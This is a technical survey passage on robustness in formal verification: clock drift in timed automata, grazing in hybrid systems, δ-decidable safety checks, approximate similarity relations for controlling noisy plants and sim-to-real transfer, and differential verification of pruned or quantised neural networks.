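If two states are equivalent in this sense, either their runs show the same labels until they meet, whichever paths they take, or both states can produce only one label sequence, the same for each. Such states remain equivalent even if the transition probabilities change during the run. In half of the 151 benchmark instances, this equivalence gave the same reduced model as ordinary bisimilarity. The largest instance had over 14 million states.

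Neither kind of robustness implies the other:

- Two separate states that have the same label and loop for ever are perturbation equivalent, since they have no probability that could change. They are not robustly bisimilar, because a new transition could let one of them leave.
- Two players who each toss a fair coin until it lands tails start in robustly bisimilar states. These are not perturbation equivalent, because changing one coin to 0.501 breaks exact equality, although the distance is then only about 0.002.

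An engineer who knows the transition graph may need only approximate equality, but fixing the graph does not by itself prevent the distance from jumping. The fair and biased coins tossed forever have the same transition graph, and their distance still jumps to 1. Fatmi and colleagues leave continuity under errors that preserve the graph for future work.

### Safe with perfect clocks, unsafe under any drift

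Small errors can also accumulate in systems without randomness. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with real-valued clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition may have a guard, which requires a clock to be above or below some constant, and it may reset clocks to zero. Model checkers such as UPPAAL can verify these automata exactly, but only under the assumption that the clocks are perfect.

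Anuj Puri showed in the late 1990s that an automaton can be safe with perfect clocks and unsafe under any drift, however slow. Kordy, Langerak and Polderman (2010), in *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*, explain this with two clocks, x and y. The automaton alternates between two locations:

- it starts in location 1 with x = 1 and y = 0;
- it can leave location 1 while x is at most 2, and then resets x;
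- it can leave location 2 once y is at least 2, and then resets y;
- it fails if y is at least 2 when it enters location 2.

Suppose the automaton has perfect clocks and enters location 1 with x = β. It can stay there for at most 2 − β, so y is at most 2 − β when it enters location 2. It must then wait at least β for y to reach 2, so x is at least β when it returns to location 1. Since β starts at 1, it never falls below 1, and y never exceeds 1 on entering location 2, so the automaton is safe, apparently with a large margin.

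Now suppose x can gain a millionth of a unit on y in each round. Then β can fall by a millionth per round and reach 0 after a million rounds. The automaton can then spend two time units in location 1 and enter location 2 with y = 2. Slower drift only postpones this failure. If failure required y to be at least 3, sufficiently slow drift would be harmless. A large robustness degree on every trajectory of the ideal model does not prevent the failure, because it covers only a shift of bounded size, and drift keeps adding to the shift.

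No algorithm can solve the general problem of finding which values of a parameter make a timed automaton with three clocks safe. Puri's method avoids this by computing the limit set

$$R=\bigcap_{r>0}\mathrm{Reach}_r ,$$

where Reach_r contains the states that the automaton can reach if clock speeds vary by a factor between 1 − r and 1 + r. If R contains no unsafe state, there is some positive drift under which the automaton stays safe, provided its guards use only ≤ and ≥.

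The method computes R starting from the ordinary analysis, which groups clock values into finitely many regions. If a region lies on a cycle, drift can gradually carry the automaton from any point in the region to any other, so the algorithm adds the whole region to R as soon as the search touches it. Kordy and colleagues used an implementation that is more efficient because it works with larger sets called stable zones.

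They applied it to a protocol that keeps video in step with sound. Video may be up to 15 milliseconds early or 150 milliseconds late. The protocol tracks the difference with a counter that falls by 1 every millisecond and rises by 40 with each video frame. If frames arrive exactly every 40 milliseconds and both streams start together, the ordinary analysis finds no errors. But any drift, however small, can make the video lose synchronisation.

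This happens because separate clocks time the milliseconds and the frames. If the millisecond clock runs slightly fast, the counter slowly falls. The protocol delays early video but cannot correct late video. If the clocks differ by 50 parts per million, an allowance of 150 milliseconds runs out in about 50 minutes. The other errors the model could report depend on clocks whose resets are tied to the signals, so drift does not accumulate and those results stayed the same. The robust analysis took 275 seconds for the synchronisation error, compared with 0.2 seconds for the ordinary analysis.

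Their tool could not search for deadlocks, but a brief manual check suggested that drift creates new ones. For instance, a frame may arrive after the longest permitted gap of 45 milliseconds, but a fast clock will show slightly more than 45, so the transition that should accept the frame is no longer available.

If devices regularly resynchronise their clocks, the errors cannot build up in this way. The ordinary analysis is then enough to prove safety under small drift for automata whose guards use only ≤ and ≥.

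Timing errors can also come from delayed reactions or imprecise measurements. *Robustness in Timed Automata* (Bouyer, Markey and Sankur, 2013) surveys work that models such errors by widening the guards. With an error of Δ, x ≤ 2 becomes x ≤ 2 + Δ, and y ≥ 2 becomes y ≥ 2 − Δ. *Robust Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Timed Automata* (Bouyer, Markey and Reynier) extends the robust analysis from safety to general linear-time properties, with algorithms that run in polynomial space.

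*A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (2012) also defines the opposite operation, narrowing a guard by Δ. Widening a narrowed guard by the same Δ gives back the original. So if an engineer programs the narrowed guards, a machine with timing errors of up to Δ will take only transitions that the verified model allows. But narrowing makes some guards impossible to satisfy. The condition x = 1 would become "x is at least 1 + Δ and at most 1 − Δ", which is never true.

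### Grazing a switching surface

In a hybrid system, a single switch can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards from the ground with speed v, in units where gravity is 1, so it can rise to v²/2. A sticky ceiling at height 2 holds the ball if it touches. With v = 2, the ball reaches the ceiling with speed zero and sticks. With v = 1.999, it rises to 1.998 and falls back to the ground. The initial speeds differ by only 0.001, but the balls end up 2 units apart, so no approximate bisimulation with a precision below 2 can relate their starting states.

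A trajectory grazes a switching surface when it touches the surface without crossing it. Grazing can make the system extremely sensitive to small differences, even if the switch is mild. If the ceiling reverses the ball's velocity instead of holding the ball, a ball with v = 2.0001 hits it at a speed of √(v² − 4) ≈ 0.02. By the time the grazing ball (v = 2) reaches its peak, the two balls' velocities differ by about 0.04, which is 400 times the original difference. For an original difference of a millionth, the factor is about 4,000. The factor grows without limit as the difference shrinks, so the motion has no Lipschitz constant near grazing, and a check that relies on one would not be valid.

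Small changes do little harm away from grazing. A ball with v = 1.9 misses the ceiling by almost 0.2. A ball with v = 2.5 hits it at a speed of 1.5, and a slightly different throw changes the time and speed of the impact only slightly. A proof about a hybrid system therefore needs a margin at every surface a trajectory approaches. The trajectory must either stay clear of the surface or cross it at a speed well above zero.

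### Deciding safety up to a numerical tolerance

A computer often cannot decide whether a trajectory exactly touches a surface. Suppose a program prints the digits of a number that is at least 0, and every digit so far is 0. The next digit may be different, so we can never prove from the digits alone that the number is exactly 0. But after enough digits, we can always conclude either that the number is above 0 or that it is below 0.001. Both are true of a number such as 0.0005, and either answer is acceptable.

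In 2012 Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke used this idea to design decision procedures for formulas about real numbers. Write θ for the numerical tolerance (the literature uses δ). To check a hybrid system, the engineer limits the running time and the number of switches, then writes "some run reaches an unsafe state" as a set of conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0. Here x contains the unknown starting values and switching times, each within a bounded range. The procedure gives one of two answers:

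- "safe", which means that no x satisfies the original conditions;
- "unsafe after a small perturbation", which means that some x satisfies the relaxed conditions f(x) ≥ −θ.

For a single condition, the search starts with a box that contains all possible values of x and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on f over the box.
2. If the upper bound is negative, discard the box.
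3. If the upper bound is not negative and the two bounds are at most θ apart, f is at least −θ everywhere in the box. Stop and report "unsafe after a small perturbation".
4. Otherwise, split the box and treat each part in the same way.

If no boxes remain, the system is safe. The search always ends, because the bounds on a continuous f get closer together as the boxes shrink. However, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

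Suppose the ball's speed is at most 1.99, so it rises no higher than about 1.98. It reaches the ceiling if v²/2 − 2 ≥ 0. With θ = 0.01, the relaxed condition requires a height of 1.99, which the ball cannot reach, so the procedure must answer "safe". With θ = 0.05, the required height is 1.95, which the ball can reach, so either answer is correct.

The answer "safe" holds exactly for the original system, but only within the chosen limits on time and switches. The other answer may be a false alarm, which the engineer can investigate with a smaller θ. If the system is safe by some margin, a small enough θ will give "safe". If a safe system has no margin, the alarm may persist for every θ, but an engineer should not rely on such a system. The engineer must also check what θ means physically, since it relaxes the conditions in the formula. For the ball, this amounts to lowering the ceiling by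 θ, but in other models it may not match any realistic error.

Without a limit on time, reachability is undecidable even for quite simple hybrid systems, because a single real number can store unlimited data. A variable between 0 and 1 can hold a sequence of bits as its binary digits. Halving the variable makes room for a new first bit, and doubling it brings the next bit to the front. With two such variables, a hybrid system can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether the system reaches a certain state amounts to deciding whether the program halts.

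Noise destroys this memory. If every step may disturb the variable by a millionth, binary digits beyond about the twentieth carry no reliable information. A bounded system then has only finitely many distinguishable states. Martin Fränzle (1999) and Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani (2001) used this observation to show that safety is decidable for classes of hybrid systems if the answer is robust, meaning it stays the same under sufficiently small noise.

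The method runs two searches side by side. One follows longer and longer exact runs until it finds an unsafe state. The other adds noise to the system and computes all states that the noisy system can reach on a finite grid, repeating this with less noise and finer grids until no unsafe state is reachable. The first search ends if the system is unsafe, and the second ends if the system stays safe under some positive noise. Both can run forever only if the system is safe but any noise at all makes it unsafe. The time the successful search will take can't be known in advance because it depends on the unknown margin.

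Some questions remain undecidable even when we allow for small errors. In 1997 Vineet Gupta, Thomas Henzinger and Radha Jagadeesan proposed that a timed automaton should accept a behaviour only if it also accepts nearby behaviours. They hoped this would make it possible to decide whether one automaton accepts every behaviour that another accepts, which is undecidable for ordinary timed automata. Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin proved in 2000 that the question is still undecidable under this definition.

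## Using a controller on a plant or in code that differs from the model

The real plant may not accept the actions that a controller chooses for a simple model, or may respond to them differently. In hierarchical control, the engineer designs the controller on the model and adds an interface function, which converts each action for the model into an action for the plant. The controller simulates the model while the plant runs, and the interface function compares the model's state with the plant's to keep the plant's output within ε of the model's.

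### Steering the plant along the model's path

Let the model be z′ = 1.1z + v and the plant x′ = 1.1x + u + w, where v and u are the inputs and w is an unknown disturbance of size at most 0.1. Both output their states. If the plant copied the model's input, the gap could grow without limit, as it did for the biased pair with factor 1.1. The interface function

$$u = v-0.6\,(x-z)$$

prevents this. Substituting it into the plant's equation gives x′ − z′ = 0.5(x − z) + w. As with the biased pair with factor 0.5, the precision is therefore 0.2, although neither system is stable. Replacing 0.6 by 1.1 would cancel the old gap completely and leave only w, for a precision of 0.1. No interface can do better, because it must choose u before it knows w.

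The correction changes the plant's input by up to 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12. If the actuator accepts inputs between −1 and 1, the model's controller can use only the range from −0.88 to 0.88, and some tasks may no longer be feasible.

The plant usually has more variables than the model. Suppose the plant is x′ = Ax + Bu with output Cx, and the model is z′ = Âz + B̂v with output Ĉz. Girard and Pappas proposed the following interface in 2009:

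$$u = Rv+Qz+K(x-Pz).$$

The matrix P turns a model state into the plant state that should accompany it, so Ĉ = CP. If P and Q also satisfy PÂ = AP + BQ, the error e = x − Pz obeys

$$e' = (A+BK)\,e+(BR-P\hat B)\,v.$$

The engineer chooses K to make old errors shrink and R to make new ones small. The term with v does not always vanish. In the earlier robot example, the model can change its velocity instantly but the real robot has to accelerate, so the precision was proportional to the model's speed.

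### Two tolerances for noisy plants

If the disturbance w is normally distributed, no finite ε holds for ever, because a large enough w will eventually occur. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, therefore combine the output tolerance ε with a probability tolerance δ. They describe both systems as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A relation R and an interface function have tolerances ε and δ if, for every related pair of states:

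- the outputs are at most ε apart;
- for every action of the model, some coupling of the two next moves puts a weight of at least 1 − δ on pairs in R, where the plant uses the action that the interface function gives.

The initial states must have such a coupling too.

Suppose w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and the interface uses the factor 1.1. The gap after each step then equals w, so δ is the probability that |w| exceeds ε. This gives δ ≈ 0.046 for ε = 0.1, 0.0027 for ε = 0.15 and 0.00006 for ε = 0.2. The engineer can choose any of these pairs, depending on whether the task allows larger output errors or more frequent failures.

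The refined controller works like the one for the alternating relation, except in how it updates the model. After measuring the plant's new state, it draws the model's new state from the coupling, conditional on that measured state. The same noise can therefore drive both the plant and a model that has its own noise. If the pair of states leaves R, a recovery controller takes over.

Let A be the set of output sequences over N steps that meet the specification. Let A₋ε contain the sequences that still meet it after any shift of up to ε at each step. Haesaert and colleagues prove that

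$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{plant}}(A)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(A_{-\varepsilon})-\big(1-(1-\delta)^{N+1}\big).$$

The term in large brackets is the earlier bound for k-step properties, with an extra factor of 1 − δ for the initial states. It counts every run in which the states leave R as a failure, so the result holds for any recovery controller. For goals without a deadline, the expected-time bound described earlier replaces this term.

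### An office kept within half a degree

Haesaert and colleagues apply the theorem to office heating. The plant is itself a mathematical model, with five variables for the building and the weather. Ten people, the sun and the outside air add random heat. The indoor temperature must stay within 0.5 degrees of its nominal value for 30 minutes (six five-minute steps).

The controller was designed on a two-variable model with δ = 0.01 and ε ≈ 0.2, so the model had to stay within about 0.3 degrees. The computation used 26 million grid points and took less than 20 minutes. It gave a success probability of 0.8412 with a numerical error of at most 0.0983, so the model succeeds with probability at least 0.7429. The plant and the model start in related states, so only the six moves can separate them. Subtracting 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.0585 for those moves leaves a guaranteed success probability of at least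 0.6844 for the five-variable plant.

In 100,000 simulated runs, the plant succeeded 99.9% of the time. The largest part of the difference between this rate and the guarantee comes from narrowing the temperature band, because the model stayed within the narrower band in only about 86% of runs. The grid computation accounts for another 11.5 percentage points, and δ for less than 6. A more accurate model, with a smaller ε, would therefore improve this guarantee more than a smaller δ would.

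A simpler study of a building with two heated zones used ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. Over 200 steps, the theorem allows about 15 exits from the relation on average, and the simulation had four. The value of 0.073 comes from treating the noise as equally strong in every direction. With the noise as specified, the probability of an exit is about 0.025 per step, or about five exits in 200 steps, which is close to the simulated result.

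Both tolerances add along a chain of models. For several plants side by side, *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) takes the largest ε and combines the probability tolerances as 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)⋯. Ten robots, each with δ = 0.01, have a joint tolerance of about 0.096 per step. Over six steps, the amount to subtract from the probability guarantee grows to 0.45, so large teams need very accurate individual models.

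### Bounding the expected gap instead

An older method, which Abate surveys, extends bisimulation functions to random systems. A stochastic bisimulation function V is at least the squared output gap. For every input to either system, the other must have an input that keeps V from increasing on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is known as a supermartingale. For any r > 0, it follows that

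$$\Pr(\text{the gap ever reaches } r)\ \le\ \frac{V(x_1,x_2)}{r^2}.$$

To see why, suppose V starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 with probability 0.02. If we stopped each run when V reached 1, the average V would be at least 0.02, but the average cannot rise above 0.01.

For example, let x′ = (0.5 + 0.4w)x, where w is now normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a copy starts 0.1 away and receives the same noise. On average, each step multiplies the squared gap between them by 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, so the squared gap is a valid V. The probability that the gap ever reaches 1 is at most 0.1² = 0.01.

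For linear systems with shared noise of this kind, semidefinite programming can find a quadratic V. The inequalities resemble those for noise-free systems, with an extra term for the variance. Abate also covers nonlinear systems in which trajectories contract strongly enough to outweigh the noise.

The relation with ε and δ usually can't provide a bound over infinite time. Such a bound is stronger, but it requires the effect of the noise to fade as the gap between the systems closes. In the plant with x′ = 1.1x + u + w, the noise has constant strength. For every r, the gap eventually exceeds r with probability 1, so V would have to be at least r² for every r, which is impossible if V is finite.

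If the expected value of V may rise by a constant c at each step, the bound over N steps becomes (V + cN)/r². With the interface factor 1.1, c is the variance 0.05² = 0.0025. If the systems start together, the probability that the gap reaches 0.2 within six steps is at most 0.375. The coupling gives a much smaller bound, about 0.0004, because it uses the fact that large values of normal noise are extremely rare. This smaller bound is not justified if the engineer knows only the variance of the noise.

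Functions of this type can also be combined, and *Compositional Construction of Infinite Abstractions for Networks of Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) uses them to simplify networks part by part. *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2015) covers systems that also make random jumps. It transfers a controller from the simplified system to the original with a bound on the error.

### Estimating the gap from runs

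If the plant's equations are unknown, the engineer has to estimate the gap between plant and model from data. One way is conformance testing, which compares recorded behaviour with the model or with explicit requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it an "empirical bridge" between symbolic models and formal guarantees, because observed violations show where a model doesn't match the physical system.

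A single run with a gap above ε disproves a claimed precision of ε, while runs without a violation provide only statistical support. If 459 independent runs all stay within ε, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of runs under the same conditions exceed it, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.01. Abate's survey describes a variant that discards a few of the largest gaps and uses the largest remaining gap as the estimate. This variant needs no assumptions about the dynamics, but it covers only the tested length of time, and the survey's version doesn't handle control inputs.

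Many engineers test in a simulator first because real runs are slow and expensive. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) assumes that the probability distribution of real trajectories is within a stated distance of the simulator's. It uses conformal inference, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 simulated runs, the error in a new simulated run is at most the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at least 0.95. If the probability of any event differs by at most 0.03 between the simulator and reality, the error in a real run is at most the 98th smallest recorded error with probability at least 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. This probability is an average over all sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a weaker guarantee. The engineer also cannot use simulated runs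 to check whether the 0.03 is correct.

Another approach estimates the one-step error at every state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a three-variable model of a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, with a detailed simulator with random errors. For each sampled state and input, they run the simulator for one step 1,000 times and measure how far the average result is from the model's prediction. They fit a function that lies above these distances, then add allowances for sampling error and for the states between samples. The controller treats the model's error as a disturbance bounded by this function.

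An earlier controller that ignored the randomness collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one had no collisions in 1,000. Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee of 95.95%, but it covers only the average trajectory and relies on estimated variances and Lipschitz constants.

The published numbers do not support this guarantee. The error bound for each position coordinate is about 0.112 per step, but the robot moves at most 0.01 per step, given its top speed of 1 and steps of 0.01 seconds. If errors could be that large, no controller could guarantee avoiding an obstacle. The confidence level is also wrong. With a variance bound of 0.007, an allowance of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, the paper's formula gives a failure probability of 0.007/(0.01² · 1,000) = 0.07 for a single coordinate, not the reported 0.0028.

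The test runs are better evidence. None of the 1,000 runs had a collision, so one can be 95% confident that the probability of a collision is below 0.3%, though only in the simulator and from the one starting state tested. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap on real robots to future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* also used data from simulators, for a pendulum and a robot with omnidirectional wheels.

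The engineer can also keep the model's equations and fit the size and form of their uncertainty to recorded data. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* does this for nonlinear models and gives probabilistic guarantees for new data. The uncertainty need not be a disturbance added to the next state, so the fitted model can be less conservative.

### Code that runs slightly late

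Running a controller as a program introduces timing errors. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 and the program's copy jumps 0.01 seconds later, their values differ by 1 during that interval, although the delay may be harmless. Comparisons between models and code therefore often combine ε with the tolerance h on matched delays.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) translate verified models into C in *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes (Full Version)*. The models are written in HCSP, a language that combines ordinary program steps with differential equations and messages between parallel processes. Xu, Talpin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HpC* that differential equations make an exact simulation relation between such a model and an executable program impossible.

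Wang and colleagues first replace each differential equation with a loop that waits for time h and then updates the variables using the Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical formula. They show that the resulting discrete model is approximately bisimilar to the original, then prove that the C program is bisimilar to the discrete model. In HCSP, sender and receiver exchange a message in a single step, whereas the C program needs several steps with locks, so they identify which of these steps corresponds to the exchange. Going from the discrete model to C adds no numerical error.

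If the equation has Lipschitz constant L and runs for time T, and the program starts with an error of at most ξ, the error at the end is at most about

$$e^{LT}\xi+\frac{e^{LT}-1}{L}\,C\,h^4,$$

where C depends on the equation. Halving the step h divides the second term by 16 but leaves the first unchanged. With L = 1 and T = 5, an initial error of 0.001 can grow to about 0.148.

The theorem for a single equation, as printed, states that a small enough h achieves any ε above ξ. This is false for ẋ = x. If the model starts at 0 and the program at 0.001, they are about 0.148 apart after five time units, however small h is. The claim holds if ε exceeds e^(LT)ξ. In the earlier work on HCSP, Yan and colleagues required all trajectories of each equation to converge to a single equilibrium, which excludes ẋ = x.

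They also required the model to be robustly safe, which roughly means that it never hovers near the boundary of a condition that the program tests. Suppose a heater should switch off at 20 degrees and the program's value for the temperature may be wrong by up to 0.01 degrees. If the room warms by 0.1 degrees per second, the program switches the heater off at most about 0.1 seconds early or late, plus the time between checks. If the temperature only just reaches 20 degrees and falls again, the program may never switch it off, which is the grazing problem from the previous section.

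The guarantee for the C program depends on similar robustness conditions and on a formal description of how a subset of C with threads behaves, so it does not cover compiler or operating system errors. Wang and colleagues tested the generated code on a detailed model of automatic cruise control, comparing it in simulation with the original model and with another C implementation.

Other tools give different guarantees. Simulink, which is common in industry, generates code from control models but relies on simulation to check it. VeriPhy generates controllers that preserve the safety properties proved for a model, but does not show that the code and the model behave alike. This is enough if safety is the only goal, but an engineer who later wants to check another property would need a new proof.

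### When the real error exceeds the assumed bound

The main objection to these certificates is that each depends on an assumed bound on the mismatch, such as the size of w, the value of δ or the distance between simulator and reality. If the true mismatch exceeds that bound, the proof does not apply to the plant. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, written by several of the researchers who developed these methods, acknowledges that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify".

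Moderately underestimating the disturbance or δ usually weakens the guarantee without destroying it. In the example with u = v − 0.6(x − z), a disturbance of up to 0.15 instead of 0.1 changes the precision from 0.2 to 0.3. In the office example, if δ were 0.02 instead of 0.01 with the same ε, the guarantee would fall from 0.684 to about 0.629. The guarantee is more sensitive when errors decay slowly, because ρ is then close to 1 and the precision e/(1 − ρ) rises steeply with the error per step, e.

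Another reply is that the assumption concerns a single step, which is much easier to test than a whole mission. A controller that samples every 0.01 seconds records 360,000 one-step errors per hour. However, successive errors are rarely independent, and an hour of calm weather includes none of the errors a storm would cause.

Some methods compute the certificate directly from data, without identifying a model. The survey explains that finite data cannot include every behaviour, so these methods need assumptions about unseen cases. They may assume that the samples are random and representative, the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant, or the system has a structure such as monotonicity. An engineer may find one of these easier to justify than a bound on the model's error, but a wrong assumption would still invalidate the certificate.

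The controller can also check the assumption while it runs. An interface function already uses the states of both the plant and the model, so it can detect when they are no longer related. In the study with two heated zones, Haesaert and colleagues then reset the model's state so that the two are related again. This restores the bound on later gaps, but it interrupts the model's run, so the original proof no longer covers the whole task.

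Detection also comes only after the error has occurred. In the one-dimensional example, a single disturbance of 0.3 can raise the gap from 0.2 to 0.4. If later disturbances stay within the assumed limit of 0.1, the gap is then at most 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on. To guarantee safety despite one such disturbance, the engineer would have to keep the model at least 0.4 from every obstacle instead of 0.2.

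## Replacing one neural network by another inside a verified system

Many controllers are neural networks, and engineers often change the network after verifying the system around it. To fit it on a small onboard computer, they may prune it by deleting weights or neurons, or quantise it by rounding its numbers to a few bits. They may also train it further on new data. The new network computes a different function, so the old proof no longer applies directly, and verifying the whole system again may take too long. Engineers can instead bound how far the two networks' outputs can differ and check whether the old proof's margin is large enough to cover that difference.

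A feedforward network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a standard test case. It uses 45 small networks in place of a two-gigabyte lookup table. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory.

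Let γ be the largest difference between the old and new networks' outputs on any single input in some region. (Most papers call this ε, but here ε is the precision of a whole system.) If the old network's outputs on that region stay more than γ away from an unsafe set, the new network's outputs are safe too. This is enough for properties of a single output. If the network controls a plant, each error also changes the inputs the network receives later, so the engineer has to track how the error propagates through the feedback loop.

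### Merging neurons and subtracting networks

In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) applied the idea of merging equivalent states to neurons. Two neurons in a layer can share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, if two neurons form a group, a neuron that receives weights 1 and 3 from them can share a group with one that receives 2 and 2, because both totals are 4. The definition resembles probabilistic bisimulation, but it adds up incoming weights instead of outgoing probabilities. Merging each group into one neuron leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

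Many networks have few neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also lets the biases and the incoming totals differ by a tolerance. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 0.8 and 1, and outputs the sum of the two neurons, 1.8x. With a tolerance of 0.2, the neurons can merge into one that has either incoming weight and the sum of the two outgoing weights. The new output is then 1.6x or 2x, and γ = 0.2 in both cases.

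Prabhakar's general bound for this example is 2.8. For a network with k layers, the bound multiplies the error of one layer by

$$\frac{(2a)^k-1}{2a-1},$$

where a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight, if the activation function is ReLU. (The theorem prints 2/a in place of 2a, but the proof gives 2a.) For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with weights up to 1, this factor is about 10¹². The bound is therefore useless for deep networks, although the true change may be small. Prabhakar reported no experiments and left them to future work.

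Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compute γ by joining the two networks into one, which runs both in parallel on the same input. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. Any tool that computes a network's reachable outputs can then bound γ by the largest output the joined network can reach. Xiang and Shao call two networks with a bounded γ approximately bisimilar, although the matching game lasts only one round because a feedforward network keeps no state from one input to the next.

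One study replaced 27 of the ACAS Xu networks with smaller ones that had two hidden layers of 10 neurons, then tried to prove a safety property of the originals by checking the small networks against an unsafe set enlarged by γ. This proved 18 of the 27 originals safe. Of the other nine, six were safe and three were not. γ was at most 0.026 for the 18 networks proved safe, and between 0.037 and 0.184 for the six safe networks that the method could not prove safe.

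Checking the 27 small networks took 13 seconds, and checking the originals took 2,238. But the nine undecided cases still required checking the original networks, which took about 1,792 of those seconds. The method therefore saved at most a fifth of the time, not counting the time needed to compute γ, which Xiang and Shao do not list. Since γ is the same whichever network replaces the other, the method would also work for an engineer who has verified a large network and wants to install a small one.

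### Following the difference through the layers

A joined network computes the exact difference between the two networks' outputs, but a verifier may still bound that difference poorly. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, many verifiers replace the ReLU with a linear formula plus an error term. For example, if the input x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25. Suppose two identical networks each contain this neuron. A verifier that treats their error terms as independent has to allow one to be 0.25 and the other −0.25, so it reports a possible difference of 0.5 between the neurons' outputs instead of 0. Later layers can enlarge this false difference.

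Differential verification avoids this by computing bounds on the difference itself at every layer. Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang introduced it for neural networks in 2020. Suppose a neuron has one input, which is x₁ in the old network and x₂ in the new one, with weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂. Before the activation function, the difference is

$$(w_1x_1+b_1)-(w_2x_2+b_2)=w_1(x_1-x_2)+(w_1-w_2)\,x_2+(b_1-b_2).$$

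The first term scales the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference that this layer creates. If the networks have similar weights, these other terms are small. A ReLU can only shrink the difference towards zero. It leaves the difference unchanged if its inputs in both networks are positive and removes it if both are negative.

For example, suppose the old network multiplies x by 2, applies ReLU and multiplies by 3, while the new one uses 2.01 and 3.01. For x between −1 and 1, the difference (old minus new) after the first multiplication is at most 0.01 in size, and the ReLU cannot increase it. The new network's value after the ReLU lies between 0 and 2.01. The formula then gives a final difference between −0.0501 and 0.03. The true range is −0.0501 to 0. Subtracting the separate output ranges, 0 to 6 and 0 to 6.0501, would only show that the difference is between −6.0501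 and 6.

For two copies of the same network, all the terms are zero, so the method proves that γ = 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example in which separate bounds fail to prove this.

Experiments with quantised networks show the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bounded each network separately and compared the results with a differential method, using ten ACAS Xu networks, three levels of rounding (6, 8 and 10 bits) and five sizes of input region. For the second-largest region, the separate bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. They therefore depended almost entirely on the size of the region. Only the differential bounds improved with more bits.

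Separate bounds can still be tighter than differential ones for small input regions. When each input could vary by about ±0.012, the better of the two separate methods gave an average interval width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for the differential method. At ±0.1, the differential method gave the narrower intervals, with an average width of 435 compared with 706. The better separate method took 0.38 seconds on average, the differential method took 0.56 seconds, and the cruder separate method took 0.002 seconds.

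### Success rates on networks of different sizes

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that bounds each network and the difference between them at the same time. If the bound on the difference is too large, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again on each part. It also searches for a counterexample, an input at which the difference exceeds the limit.

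The table covers ACAS Xu networks, for which the limit on γ was 0.05, and networks that recognise handwritten digits, for which it was 1. "2 × 100" means two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Networks | Change | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5–30% of neurons removed | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Digits, 2 × 100 | 5% of neurons removed | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 |
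| Digits, 2 × 100 to 3 × 1,024, one output only | 5% of neurons removed | 1,089 | 457 | 242 | 390 |
| Digits, 2 × 100 to 3 × 1,024 | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 310 | 2,406 |

Each query had a time limit of two minutes on an ordinary desktop processor. VeryDiff settled almost every ACAS Xu query but could not decide three quarters of the queries about retrained digit networks. Retraining changes many weights, so each layer adds more to the difference between the two networks.

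Tracking the difference helped most when there were many inputs. Without it, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the ACAS Xu queries, because it can divide a five-input region finely enough. Digit images have 784 inputs, and switching off difference tracking reduced the number of proofs in the second row from 352 to 23. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 121 of the ACAS Xu queries and 175 of the 701 digit queries when applied to joined networks.

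The basic differential method needs corresponding neurons in both networks. If pruning has removed a neuron, a verifier can substitute one that always outputs zero. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to replacement networks that use polynomials in place of the original activation functions so that they can compute on encrypted data.

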